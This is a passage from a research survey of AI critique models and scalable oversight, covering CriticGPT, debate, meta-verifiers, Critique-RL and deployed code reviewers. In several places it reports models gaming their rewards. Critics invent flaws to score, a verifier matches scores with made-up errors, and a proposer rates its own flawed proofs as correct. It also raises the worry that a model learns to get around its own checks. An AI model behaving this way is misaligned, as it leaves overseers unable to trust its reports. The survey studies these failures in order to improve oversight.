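The CriticGPT team proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping the results would be closer to models' own mistakes. Choi and colleagues did something similar for repair, training one model both to insert bugs and to fix them. They rewarded it for inserting bugs that it could fix on some attempts but not others. The bugs became harder but also less realistic, and performance on human-made bugs rose at first and then declined. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which trained a model in the same two roles on whole software projects, reports that with a plain prompt the inserted bugs collapsed into superficial one-line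 changes.

Choi and colleagues improved their results with a small set of realistic examples, 900 reference bugs from people and other models. They rewarded the model for inserting bugs that resembled these, and sometimes had it repair the reference bugs. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and even 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. Automatic tests can confirm that a program is broken, but a model that plants bugs also needs some indication of what real mistakes look like, which CriticGPT's contractors had to judge for themselves.

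### What people and critics did together

Contractors working with CriticGPT received its critique already filled in and could change it freely. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added new ones or edited the wording.

On both kinds of bugs, people working with CriticGPT wrote considerably more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. These results fit the description of people as a filter, which can remove false bugs but can't add ones that CriticGPT missed.

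A critic could make fewer false complaints simply by making fewer complaints, so the useful comparison is between the teams and CriticGPT alone at different settings of the length modifier. For a given number of nitpicks and hallucinations, a person with CriticGPT produced a more comprehensive critique than CriticGPT alone did at any setting the researchers tried.

This is some evidence that checking a complaint is easier than finding the flaw, which is the assumption behind critics. When CriticGPT pointed out a bug that contractors would have missed, they kept the comment in the critique, and they deleted enough false complaints to improve the result. They didn't catch every false complaint, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucination.

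The announcement also says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% from the table, which measures how often another contractor preferred their critique, not how often they judged the code correctly. When the team measured correctness directly, on hard competition problems, critiques brought no significant improvement.

Adding a person also did not make critiques clearly more popular. Contractors preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to human ones about as often as they preferred the teams' critiques to human ones, and the intervals overlap. The case for teams is their lower rate of false complaints, which matters if those complaints would mislead whoever gives the final rating.

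### Answers that a rater had called flawless

The team also tried CriticGPT, without the search, on material it had not been specially trained to critique. They took a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

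The two percentages refer to different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critic made raters four times as good at finding serious problems. Raters found serious problems in 24% of the answers the critic flagged, and in 6% of supposedly flawless answers in general. If the critic flagged a share *f* of the answers, its reviewers found serious problems in 0.24 × *f* of the whole set. That is more than 6% only if the critic flagged over a quarter of the answers, and McAleese and colleagues don't report how many it flagged.

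Nobody knew the right rating for these answers either, so some reviewers may have accepted an exaggerated complaint. A reviewer who sees a specific objection is also likely to be harsher than one who sees only the answer.

The result is still useful for deciding which answers to check again. A developer who can review only some of the data would find a serious problem in roughly one in four answers that the critic flags, compared with about one in seventeen chosen at random. Starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest on the critics' reward model raised the chance of finding a problem further and reduced the number of hallucinations.

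OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its rating pipeline. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT proved unsuitable for practical deployment, although it influenced the methods behind OpenAI's later code reviewer.

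## 2024: What the code critic left unproved, and how far it stood from debate

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did. But RLHF requires raters to pick the better of two answers, and catching more bugs doesn't guarantee better picks. McAleese and colleagues tested directly whether the critic helped raters pick better, and report in an appendix that it made no significant difference.

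### Picking the program that works

The problems resembled those in DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of competition problems with tests for checking solutions. For each hard problem, the team sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to get one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs, each with one critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. They couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Critiques raised it only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance.

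McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. The problems had to be very hard, because contractors would have found the right program for easier ones without help, and ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them. The critic read each program only once. If ChatGPT solves a problem in one attempt out of 200, the working program is the best of 200 tries, and the critic has no access to the test suite that identified it.

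A less hopeful explanation is that a model that almost never solves a problem may not understand it well enough to say why an attempt fails, however much computing power it uses. The team did little to test whether more computing power would help the critic, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also used an early critic without the search procedure. The main advantage of a good critique of a program is that the rater can try the input on which the program supposedly fails, but raters weren't allowed to run code.

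By 2024, OpenAI had tried twice to show that a model's critiques help people choose correctly. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues could attribute their null result partly to the lack of reliable right answers, which the 2024 experiment did have.

### Bugs that the discriminator missed

In 2022, a positive critique-discriminator gap had suggested that models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. The CriticGPT team revisited this with the discriminators it had trained to spot tampered code, adding good and bad code from other sources to make them as accurate as possible. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

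Comparing how many bugs a discriminator detects with how many a critic explains can't show whether the critic finds bugs that the discriminator misses. Suppose the discriminator detects 80 of 100 bugs and the critic explains 70. The gap of 10 suggests that the model detects some bugs it can't explain. But the critic's 70 could include 10 of the 20 bugs that the discriminator missed, in which case the two together find 90. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows, and they did not pursue the gap.

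This weakens one of the hopes of 2022, when Saunders and colleagues thought that closing the gap would mean a model could explain why every poor answer is poor. If discriminators miss much of what critics can explain, they may also miss flaws that the model could detect in some other way. A gap of zero would then be less reassuring than it sounds, though a positive gap can still be a warning.

The 54% figure is somewhat generous to the critics, because a critic can list several complaints and succeed if one matches the known bug, while a discriminator must give a single score. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often the critics raised false alarms on similar code without a bug.

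Many newer reward models do both jobs. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes models that write a critique along with a score or a preference between two answers. That raises the question of whether a right verdict rests on the right reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests this by having GPT-5.5 turn people's written feedback into a checklist of reasons and comparing the critique with it:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

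Here *a* is the number of claims in the critique, *h* is the number of reasons on the checklist, and *M* measures how much the two lists match. A critique with four claims, three of which fully match reasons on a five-item checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. A model scores near zero if it picks the better answer for reasons that are not on the checklist.

### No model learned from the assisted ratings

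McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test of a critic would be to train two coding models, one on ratings from contractors who had critiques and one on ratings from contractors who didn't, and compare the code they write. They decided against it because of the cost. Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had named training on assisted ratings as a possible next step. Neither project therefore showed that using a critic leads to a better model.

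The CriticGPT team assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but acknowledged that this could fail if critics removed some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

Consistent errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose raters pick the better of two programs 80% of the time, and false complaints then reverse 30% of their verdicts at random. They now pick the better program 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so the reward model still learns the right preference, but more weakly. Suppose instead that the critic always objects to one harmless habit, such as catching errors broadly, and raters side with the critic in 60% of comparisons. The reward model learns that the habit is bad, and training removes it. CriticGPT exaggerated the danger of this habit in its critique of the `/safedir` function.

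### When people only defer to the model

McAleese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that people and models can be more accurate together than either is alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant made by Anthropic. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and others from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed per question.

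| Questions | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.4% |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 59.2% | 76.8% |

With better prompting, the model alone reached 65.6% and 66.9%, still well below the teams. Bowman and colleagues reported that participants cross-examined the assistant, for example by asking about each option in a new conversation.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested that people may have used a simpler strategy for MMLU, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

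A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Each question has four options, so a person who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 57.2% means that *k* is 42.9%. If the person leaves the other 57.1% of the questions to a model that gets 57.2% of them right, the team scores

42.9% + 57.1% × 0.572 = 75.6%

The actual result was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize what they know and that the model does just as well on the questions they don't know. But the calculation shows that a team could do this well without anyone evaluating any of the model's arguments.

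Such a team does well only because the person knows things the model doesn't. If the model knows everything the person knows, the team is exactly as accurate as the model. The strategy therefore stops working in the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

The transcripts give this account some support. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. However, people also ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern could arise even if asking helped.

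Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where few people could know the answer in advance. Participants often asked the assistant for a quotation and checked it against the story. This is much closer to what a critic offers, since the model points to something and the person checks it. The reanalysis does not undermine the QuALITY half of the result.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose two-option questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, and told participants that the AI, which was 75% accurate, was right most of the time.

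In the preliminary experiment, 192 people were right 55% of the time before questioning GPT-3.5. Half of them only questioned the model and were then right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The other half first read the model's arguments for both options and were then right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that this second group did better when the model was wrong. That analysis was exploratory, but it supports showing people the case against an answer.

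In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and had about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, although their individual scores varied widely.

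Doing research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. GPT-4's research suggestions were also mediocre. For the questions it had answered incorrectly, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson to the right answer.

None of this help was a critique. A critic claims to have found a flaw, whereas a list of things to look up leaves the person to find it. Recchia and colleagues say that their null results are weak evidence about stronger methods. Their lasting point is that a method should beat the baseline of simply trusting the model. They knew of no published test in which a method had done this with human judges and a frontier model arguing for the answer it preferred.

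The contractors who worked with CriticGPT partly meet that standard. They could have deferred to it by leaving its comments unchanged, but they deleted enough false ones to improve on CriticGPT alone. However, the only evidence for this improvement is other contractors' ratings.

### Element by element

| | Debate, 2018 proposal | Summary critic, 2022 | CriticGPT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the critic learn from? | The judge's verdict; it wins what the proposer loses | Critiques that people wrote | A reward model fitted to contractors' rankings of critiques |
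| Does the proposer learn to withstand the critic? | Yes, through self-play | No | No, but contractors planted bugs to get past the critic |
| Can the proposer reply? | Yes | No | No |
| How long is the exchange? | Alternating statements up to a limit | One answer and up to eight critiques | One answer and one critique with several comments |
| Who judges? | A person, or a reward model trained to predict that person's verdicts | Raters with the source text | Contractors, who usually know of a planted bug when they rate critiques for training |
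| What does the theory promise? | Perfect play before a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question; this is only an analogy for real debates | Nothing about the trained critic; the analogy for two steps motivates the work | Nothing |

The first row makes the largest difference. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs formally. If the judge accepts the first debater's case with probability *p*, the first debater earns *p* and the second earns 1 − *p*, so the second can gain only by lowering *p*. CriticGPT's reward, by contrast, didn't depend on the verdict on the code.

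A debater who critiques the correct version of the function that makes *n* separate empty lists earns 0 for admitting that it works, but an average of 0.2 for inventing a bug that fools the judge 20% of the time. Debate relies on the proposer's reply to expose the invented bug. Nobody replied on behalf of the code that CriticGPT reviewed, so only the contractor's dislike of fake problems discouraged it from inventing bugs.

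A helper could instead report that it found nothing, but OpenAI's systems made little use of this option. The 2022 model had to critique even a perfect answer, although a separate score could indicate whether a critique was worth requesting. CriticGPT trained mostly on code with a planted bug, and its search procedure forced it to quote a passage and comment on it. Both critics therefore had some of a debate opponent's bias toward finding fault, but neither faced a proposer that could reply.

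The guarantees also depend on debate being a game. In *Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that wins with at least a fixed probability, whatever the opponent does. Nobody can state such a result for CriticGPT, because its proposer has no strategy to choose. CriticGPT's value has to be measured separately for each kind of task and each group of raters.

### Where the parts came from

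Debate's clearest contribution was an argument for giving a judge critiques rather than some other kind of help. In the introduction to their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues imagined "a system trained to both give answers and point out flaws in answers". The 2022 model fits that description closely, and its use of one network for both jobs resembles debate between two copies of the same model.

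CriticGPT's design came from recursive reward modelling. It implemented the first half of the 2018 plan by Leike and colleagues, since it is an assistant trained on people's ratings of its help. Authorship also supports this link, since Leike co-wrote the plan and both critic papers, while none of debate's three authors co-wrote either critic paper.

Much of the rest could have been done without either theory. Programmers review each other's code, and researchers had been training neural networks to help with code review since at least 2018. CriticGPT's training followed OpenAI's usual procedure for ChatGPT. Earlier work on self-correction had even trained critics with reinforcement learning. *RL4F* (2023) trained a model to imitate written critiques, then used PPO to make its critiques more useful to GPT-3, which used them to correct its own answers.

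A team that had never heard of debate could therefore have built something like CriticGPT. That team would have been less likely to measure whether a model's critiques keep up with what it can detect, or to worry about what happens once people can't check the critiques. It is harder to say how close tampering is to debate. Contractors who search for bugs that the current critic misses work against it, as a debater would, but they reveal the bugs afterward and are on the same side as the critic.

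### Are these critics descendants of debate?

The case for calling critique models descendants of debate is that their exchange of an answer, an objection and a verdict has the form of a two-step debate. The 2022 paper justifies this form with the complexity argument from the debate proposal, and also reports a test of a simple version of debate with the same model. If a developer rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the answer and the proposer when the judge accepted it, the system would be a two-step debate, without any change to what the judge sees.

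The case against descent from debate rests on incentives, and the researchers' own descriptions support it. Leike and colleagues listed debate among the alternatives to their plan. Saunders and colleagues described their assistance experiment as preparation for two-step recursive reward modelling and treated debate as a separate question. Bowman and colleagues grouped that work with recursive reward modelling and wrote that the full debate protocol requires training the two sides with adversarial incentives. McAleese and colleagues called a critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and warned that it may be substantially weaker than consultancy or debate, in which a model can explain a problem to the judge over several steps.

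Real debate was technically possible by 2024. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read.

The case against is stronger. Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie when both sides are trying to win. No model in OpenAI's two projects was rewarded for getting a false answer past a critic, so neither CriticGPT's success with planted bugs nor its failure on competition problems is evidence for or against that claim. The reason for seeking objections came from debate, but the critics' training and purpose came from recursive reward modelling.

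## 2025 and 2026: Critics of critics, critics trained without raters, and automated code review

CriticGPT learned from contractors, who agreed more about the bugs they had planted than about the other problems a critique raised. Researchers have since tried using a second critique to check the first, and rewarding critics for results that a program can verify. Meanwhile, software companies have begun using automated code reviewers every day.

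### Judging a critique of a critique

At the third level of the 2022 hierarchy, people judge a critique of a critique, which helps only if this is easier than judging the first critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (not the team that studied misled raters) tested whether it is in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). They reasoned that a long proof is hard to review, but that a critique of it has already picked out the steps that matter.

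They recruited 32 university graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, ranging from English reading comprehension to visual puzzles. Participants did different jobs on different questions:

- Answer: solve the question alone.
- Critique: read two people's answers with their reasoning, compare them, and choose an answer.
- Critique of critiques: read the same two answers and two critiques of them, and choose an answer.

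These critics had to answer the question themselves and didn't have to find fault with anything. Their accuracy rose with each level on all five sets. But the person at the last level, who critiques critiques, has four earlier attempts to draw on, so a fair comparison has to count all five pieces of work. With the same effort, five people could answer separately and vote, or three people could critique the same two answers and vote.

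| Questions | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Most of the gain disappears in this comparison. The critique of critiques beats the better of the two votes by 0 to 4 points, and one question is worth 1.6 points. Over all five sets, the advantage is about four questions out of 320. The team also tried a further level on English and mathematics, where it beat the best vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points, or about two questions each.

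The time people took is somewhat better evidence that the job gets easier. On four of the five sets, people at the last level were faster than people answering alone, and on Chinese reading the average fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. They may have saved some of that time by accepting an answer that earlier participants agreed on. They also felt more confident, but so did the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment who were researching a wrong AI answer.

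Wen, Lou and colleagues then had two Qwen2.5 models write the answers and critiques, using questions on which the models outperformed the participants. People working alone answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones correctly. After reading two answers from the larger model, they got 68.8% and 67.2% right, slightly more than the model's own 63.3% and 65.6%. Adding the model's critiques changed little, raising accuracy to 70.3% in mathematics and lowering it to 64.1% in English. Adding a third level, critiques of those critiques, lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. The team did not compare these results with votes that took the same effort.

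Models that did every job themselves mostly failed to improve on their first answers. When only one of the two answers was right, Gemma 2 9B ended up with it 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56%. When both were wrong, Qwen2.5 found the right answer in only 1% of cases. These were small models from 2024 with no special training in critique.

### A verifier that has to justify its complaints

The Chinese company DeepSeek did train a model to check critiques, as part of a system for proving theorems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with a critic they called a verifier. It read a proof, listed the problems and gave a score *s′* of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their score *s*:

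R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward had a loophole. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if it invented the error. To close the loophole, the team had experts rate the verifier's lists of problems and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was R_score × R_meta, so a correct score with an invented reason could earn nothing.

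On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and its ratings had also been part of the verifier's training reward. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The verifier then supplied the reward for a proposer that wrote proofs. When Shao and colleagues prompted the proposer to write and check a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the proposer's own review. A correct proof with an accurate review earns 1. A proof that deserves 0 earns 0.24 if the review describes its errors accurately and nothing if the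 review calls it perfect.

The meta-verifier also allowed new proofs to be labeled without people. The verifier examined each proof many times, and a complaint counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof got full marks if no complaint was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

Repeated checking increases recall. If a verifier detects a certain flaw in only one reading out of ten, the chance that it misses the flaw in 64 independent readings is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier can't recognize the flaw. False alarms also accumulate. A verifier that reports a nonexistent flaw in one reading out of a hundred would pass a correct proof 64 times in a row only 53% of the time, so a search that requires 64 passes needs a verifier that rarely raises false alarms.

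DeepSeek used that rule when it tested the system on competition problems. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, and their grades are better evidence for the verifier than the meta-verifier's ratings. The system depends on the assumption that checking a complaint is easier than finding a flaw. Shao and colleagues report observing this while labeling data, and add that models need fewer examples to learn to check complaints than to find flaws.

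In a debate, the proposer's rebuttal would show that the critic had invented a flaw. Here the meta-verifier does this instead, although it is not rewarded for defending the proof.

### Critics rewarded for better answers

DeepSeek still needed experts to rate critiques at the start. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) did without such ratings by using mathematics problems with known answers. Their training loop has four steps:

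1. A proposer, which doesn't change during this training, answers a question.
2. The critic says whether the answer is right and how to improve it.
3. The proposer writes a new answer.
4. A program compares the new answer with the known one and rewards the critic if they match.

The critique goes back to the proposer, and no judge reads it. Critics rewarded only for the final result left too many wrong answers unchanged. Critics given a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, caused the proposer to abandon right answers.

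An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the critic approves it, the proposer keeps it. If the critic objects, the proposer fixes a wrong answer 40% of the time and makes a right one wrong 40% of the time.

| The critic's response | Chance that the final answer is right | Reward for a right final answer | Reward with the bonus for corrections |
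|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Object | 54% | 0.54 | 0.20 |

If a critic can't tell whether an answer is right, it does best by always approving under the plain reward and by always objecting under the other reward. It would earn more under both if it could tell, and 82% of the final answers would be right. But in the experiments, these rewards made the critic better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other kind.

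Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic's verdicts first. In the first stage, it earned a reward only for correctly saying whether the answer was right. In the second, it earned 1 for a right final answer plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5 models as both proposer and critic:

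| Critic | Final accuracy, 3B model | Correct verdicts, 3B | Final accuracy, 7B model | Correct verdicts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the result | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Critique-RL improved the verdicts much more than the final answers. When the team supplied perfect verdicts, the 3B model's final accuracy was 53.3%, so mistaken verdicts had lowered it by about 5 points. Most of the remaining errors were answers that the proposer failed to correct even with a critique.

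The method also used compute efficiently. Answering, critiquing and rewriting *K* times and then voting was more accurate than voting on 3*K* plain answers. Mirzaei's comparison found no such advantage for models that critique themselves, which suggests that training the critic matters.

The reward depends on the verdict and the final answer, not on whether the reported flaw exists. A critic could therefore solve the problem itself, tell the proposer the result and receive the full reward with an invented criticism. That would help the proposer but could mislead a judge who relied on the critique to decide whether the original answer was sound.

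### Weak critics for strong models

The debate proposal called for evenly matched debaters. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic much weaker than the proposer. They argued that a critic can help without knowing the answer, for instance by pointing out a condition the proposer has neglected.

They first tested this without any training. Critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond. In another pairing, Qwen3-8B solved 75.0% of 60 competition problems with a weak critic and 71.7% without one, a difference of two problems.

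The comparison lacks a condition in which the strong model rewrites its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. One result on IFEval supports this possibility. With 16 attempts per question, at least one was right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the team repeated the test with a critique chosen, where possible, because it had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score was still 88.0%.

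On GPQA Diamond, such bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critique mattered more there. But random guessing can score highly on this measure when the questions are multiple-choice. Sixteen random guesses among four options will include the right one 99% of the time, so anything that makes a model's answers more varied can raise the score.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training, in a method called on-policy critique distillation (OPCD):

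1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The strong model rewrites each answer with the critique's help. The critique stays in the training set only if the new answer is correct and the critique meets a standard of relevance and usefulness.
3. The strong model rereads its original answer with the critique in view, which changes the probabilities it gives to each next word. Training pushes the model toward those probabilities when it can't see the critique.

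The aim is for the model to behave as if it had received good criticism. On IFEval, its average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Results on the science questions were weaker. A 4-billion-parameter model started at 38.2% on 121 held-out questions, peaked at 42.7% in the sixth round of training and finished at 39.3%. Stopping at the peak would have meant using the same questions to choose the model and to measure its improvement.

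Jin and colleagues present OPCD as a method for cases where reliable labels may not exist. But its filter keeps a critique only if the rewritten answer is correct, so the method still needs people or programs that know the answers, even though the weak model produces useful criticism without knowing them.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Researchers need examples in which experts have identified the flaws to test whether critics report the actual ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with a smaller set of law questions. The datasets contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Some of the flawed solutions contain mistakes that models made on their own, while others contain errors that people or models introduced deliberately.

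The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, why. Another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes. For programs, the researchers also tested whether models could judge a critique. They gave the model a program and an argument that the program did or didn't work, and asked what was wrong with the argument.

| Material | Best model at telling sound from flawed (F1) | Best model at naming the flaw | Human experts at naming the flaw |
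|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about programs that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | – | 40% | 26% |

F1 combines precision and recall, so its values aren't directly comparable with the percentages. GPT-4o's results are the clearest sign that the two abilities differ. It recognized flawed science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but was worse at naming the flaw.

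The last row of the table is the most relevant to critics of critics. An argument can be right that a program fails but wrong about which line is at fault. Critique-RL's verdict reward would accept such an argument, while DeepSeek's meta-verifier is designed to catch the error. The best model identified the mistake in only 40% of these arguments. The experts also scored low, which suggests that people often disagree about what is wrong with these arguments, so some of the models' failures may be differences of opinion. Recchia and colleagues also found that both people and models tended to overlook errors in arguments with the right conclusion.

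### Code reviewers in daily use

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and others now also have models review pull requests. The people who read the models' comments usually know the code, can run it and may have written it, which gives them an advantage over CriticGPT's contractors, though a smaller one when a model wrote the change.

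OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. CriticGPT saw a short block of code, whereas this reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. They wanted it to post a comment only if the expected benefit was positive:

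P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A comment that would save two hours by catching a bug is worth posting if it has more than a 12% chance of being right. A comment about style that would save 5 minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right.

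Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks they use when training models to write code, accepting some false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, while an automated reviewer in daily use often has to infer what the programmer intended.

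By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and checking every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The rate was 46% for code that OpenAI's coding agent had written by itself and 53% for code written by people.

The reviewer and the agent are the same underlying model, so the lower rate could mean that the model is worse at criticizing its own work, as Lu and colleagues' results would suggest. It could also mean that people take less care over code they didn't write. In a separate test on known bugs, reducing the reviewer's computing budget lowered its recall more on model-written code than on human-written code. OpenAI's team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but says it has no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get around its own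 checks.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer the company runs on nearly all its pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check them to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

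Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it, so precision could be lower than 99%. Acceptance rates have a similar problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem are different events. It cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko, where programmers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but this figure doesn't show how many real problems they fixed. According to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub measures quality in actual use by users' reactions and by whether they resolve an issue before merging.

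Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes a model that writes the code change after a human reviewer has pointed out a problem. The team aimed for 50% precision, then hid the kinds of suggestion that often failed, and programmers accepted a larger share of the rest. Another internal tool, AutoCommenter, writes the criticism itself. According to DX's *Using AI to encourage best practices in the code review process*, it flags violations of Google's coding guidelines and links to the relevant rule. In *Conductor Update*, Aitbayev, Shanware and Kornder (2026) announced automated reviews for users of Google's command-line coding tool.

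Google also pays for the computing behind Sashiko, which reviews every change submitted to the Linux kernel's main mailing list. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the system found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent fixes, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test, because a bug caught in review never needs a later fix. The test therefore shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that people miss, but it doesn't measure how many bugs Sashiko misses that people would catch.

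The evidence on Sashiko's false alarms is informal. Kernel developer pbonzini (2026) wrote in *Everyone insane or what?* that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He compared the effort of dealing with false alarms to that of answering a maintainer's questions. Sashiko found six things worth improving in one of his own series of changes.

Meta has gone further for changes it considers low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a change can take effect without human review. It approves a change only if its confidence in every part is at least 8 out of 10. This model acts as the judge, and its errors matter in the opposite way, because a false alarm only sends the change to a person, while a missed bug goes into use.

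### Whether critics reached the raters

In 2024, OpenAI announced that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating work, but it didn't say how many raters or ratings this would involve. In its 2025 account of its code reviewer, the company didn't say whether it had carried out the plan.

The same account describes automated checks in the training of OpenAI's coding models, but these checks supply the reward directly instead of helping a person decide. The people known to work with critics every day are programmers reviewing code. None of these companies' accounts describes a test of whether ratings made with a critic's help train a better model, which the CriticGPT team had considered too expensive.

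## 2026: One critique compared with a full debate

CriticGPT and most later critics give the judge one critique, without the replies that the debate proposal relied on. In 2026 two groups measured how much the later rounds of debate add. Both used models as judges, and neither trained its debaters to win.

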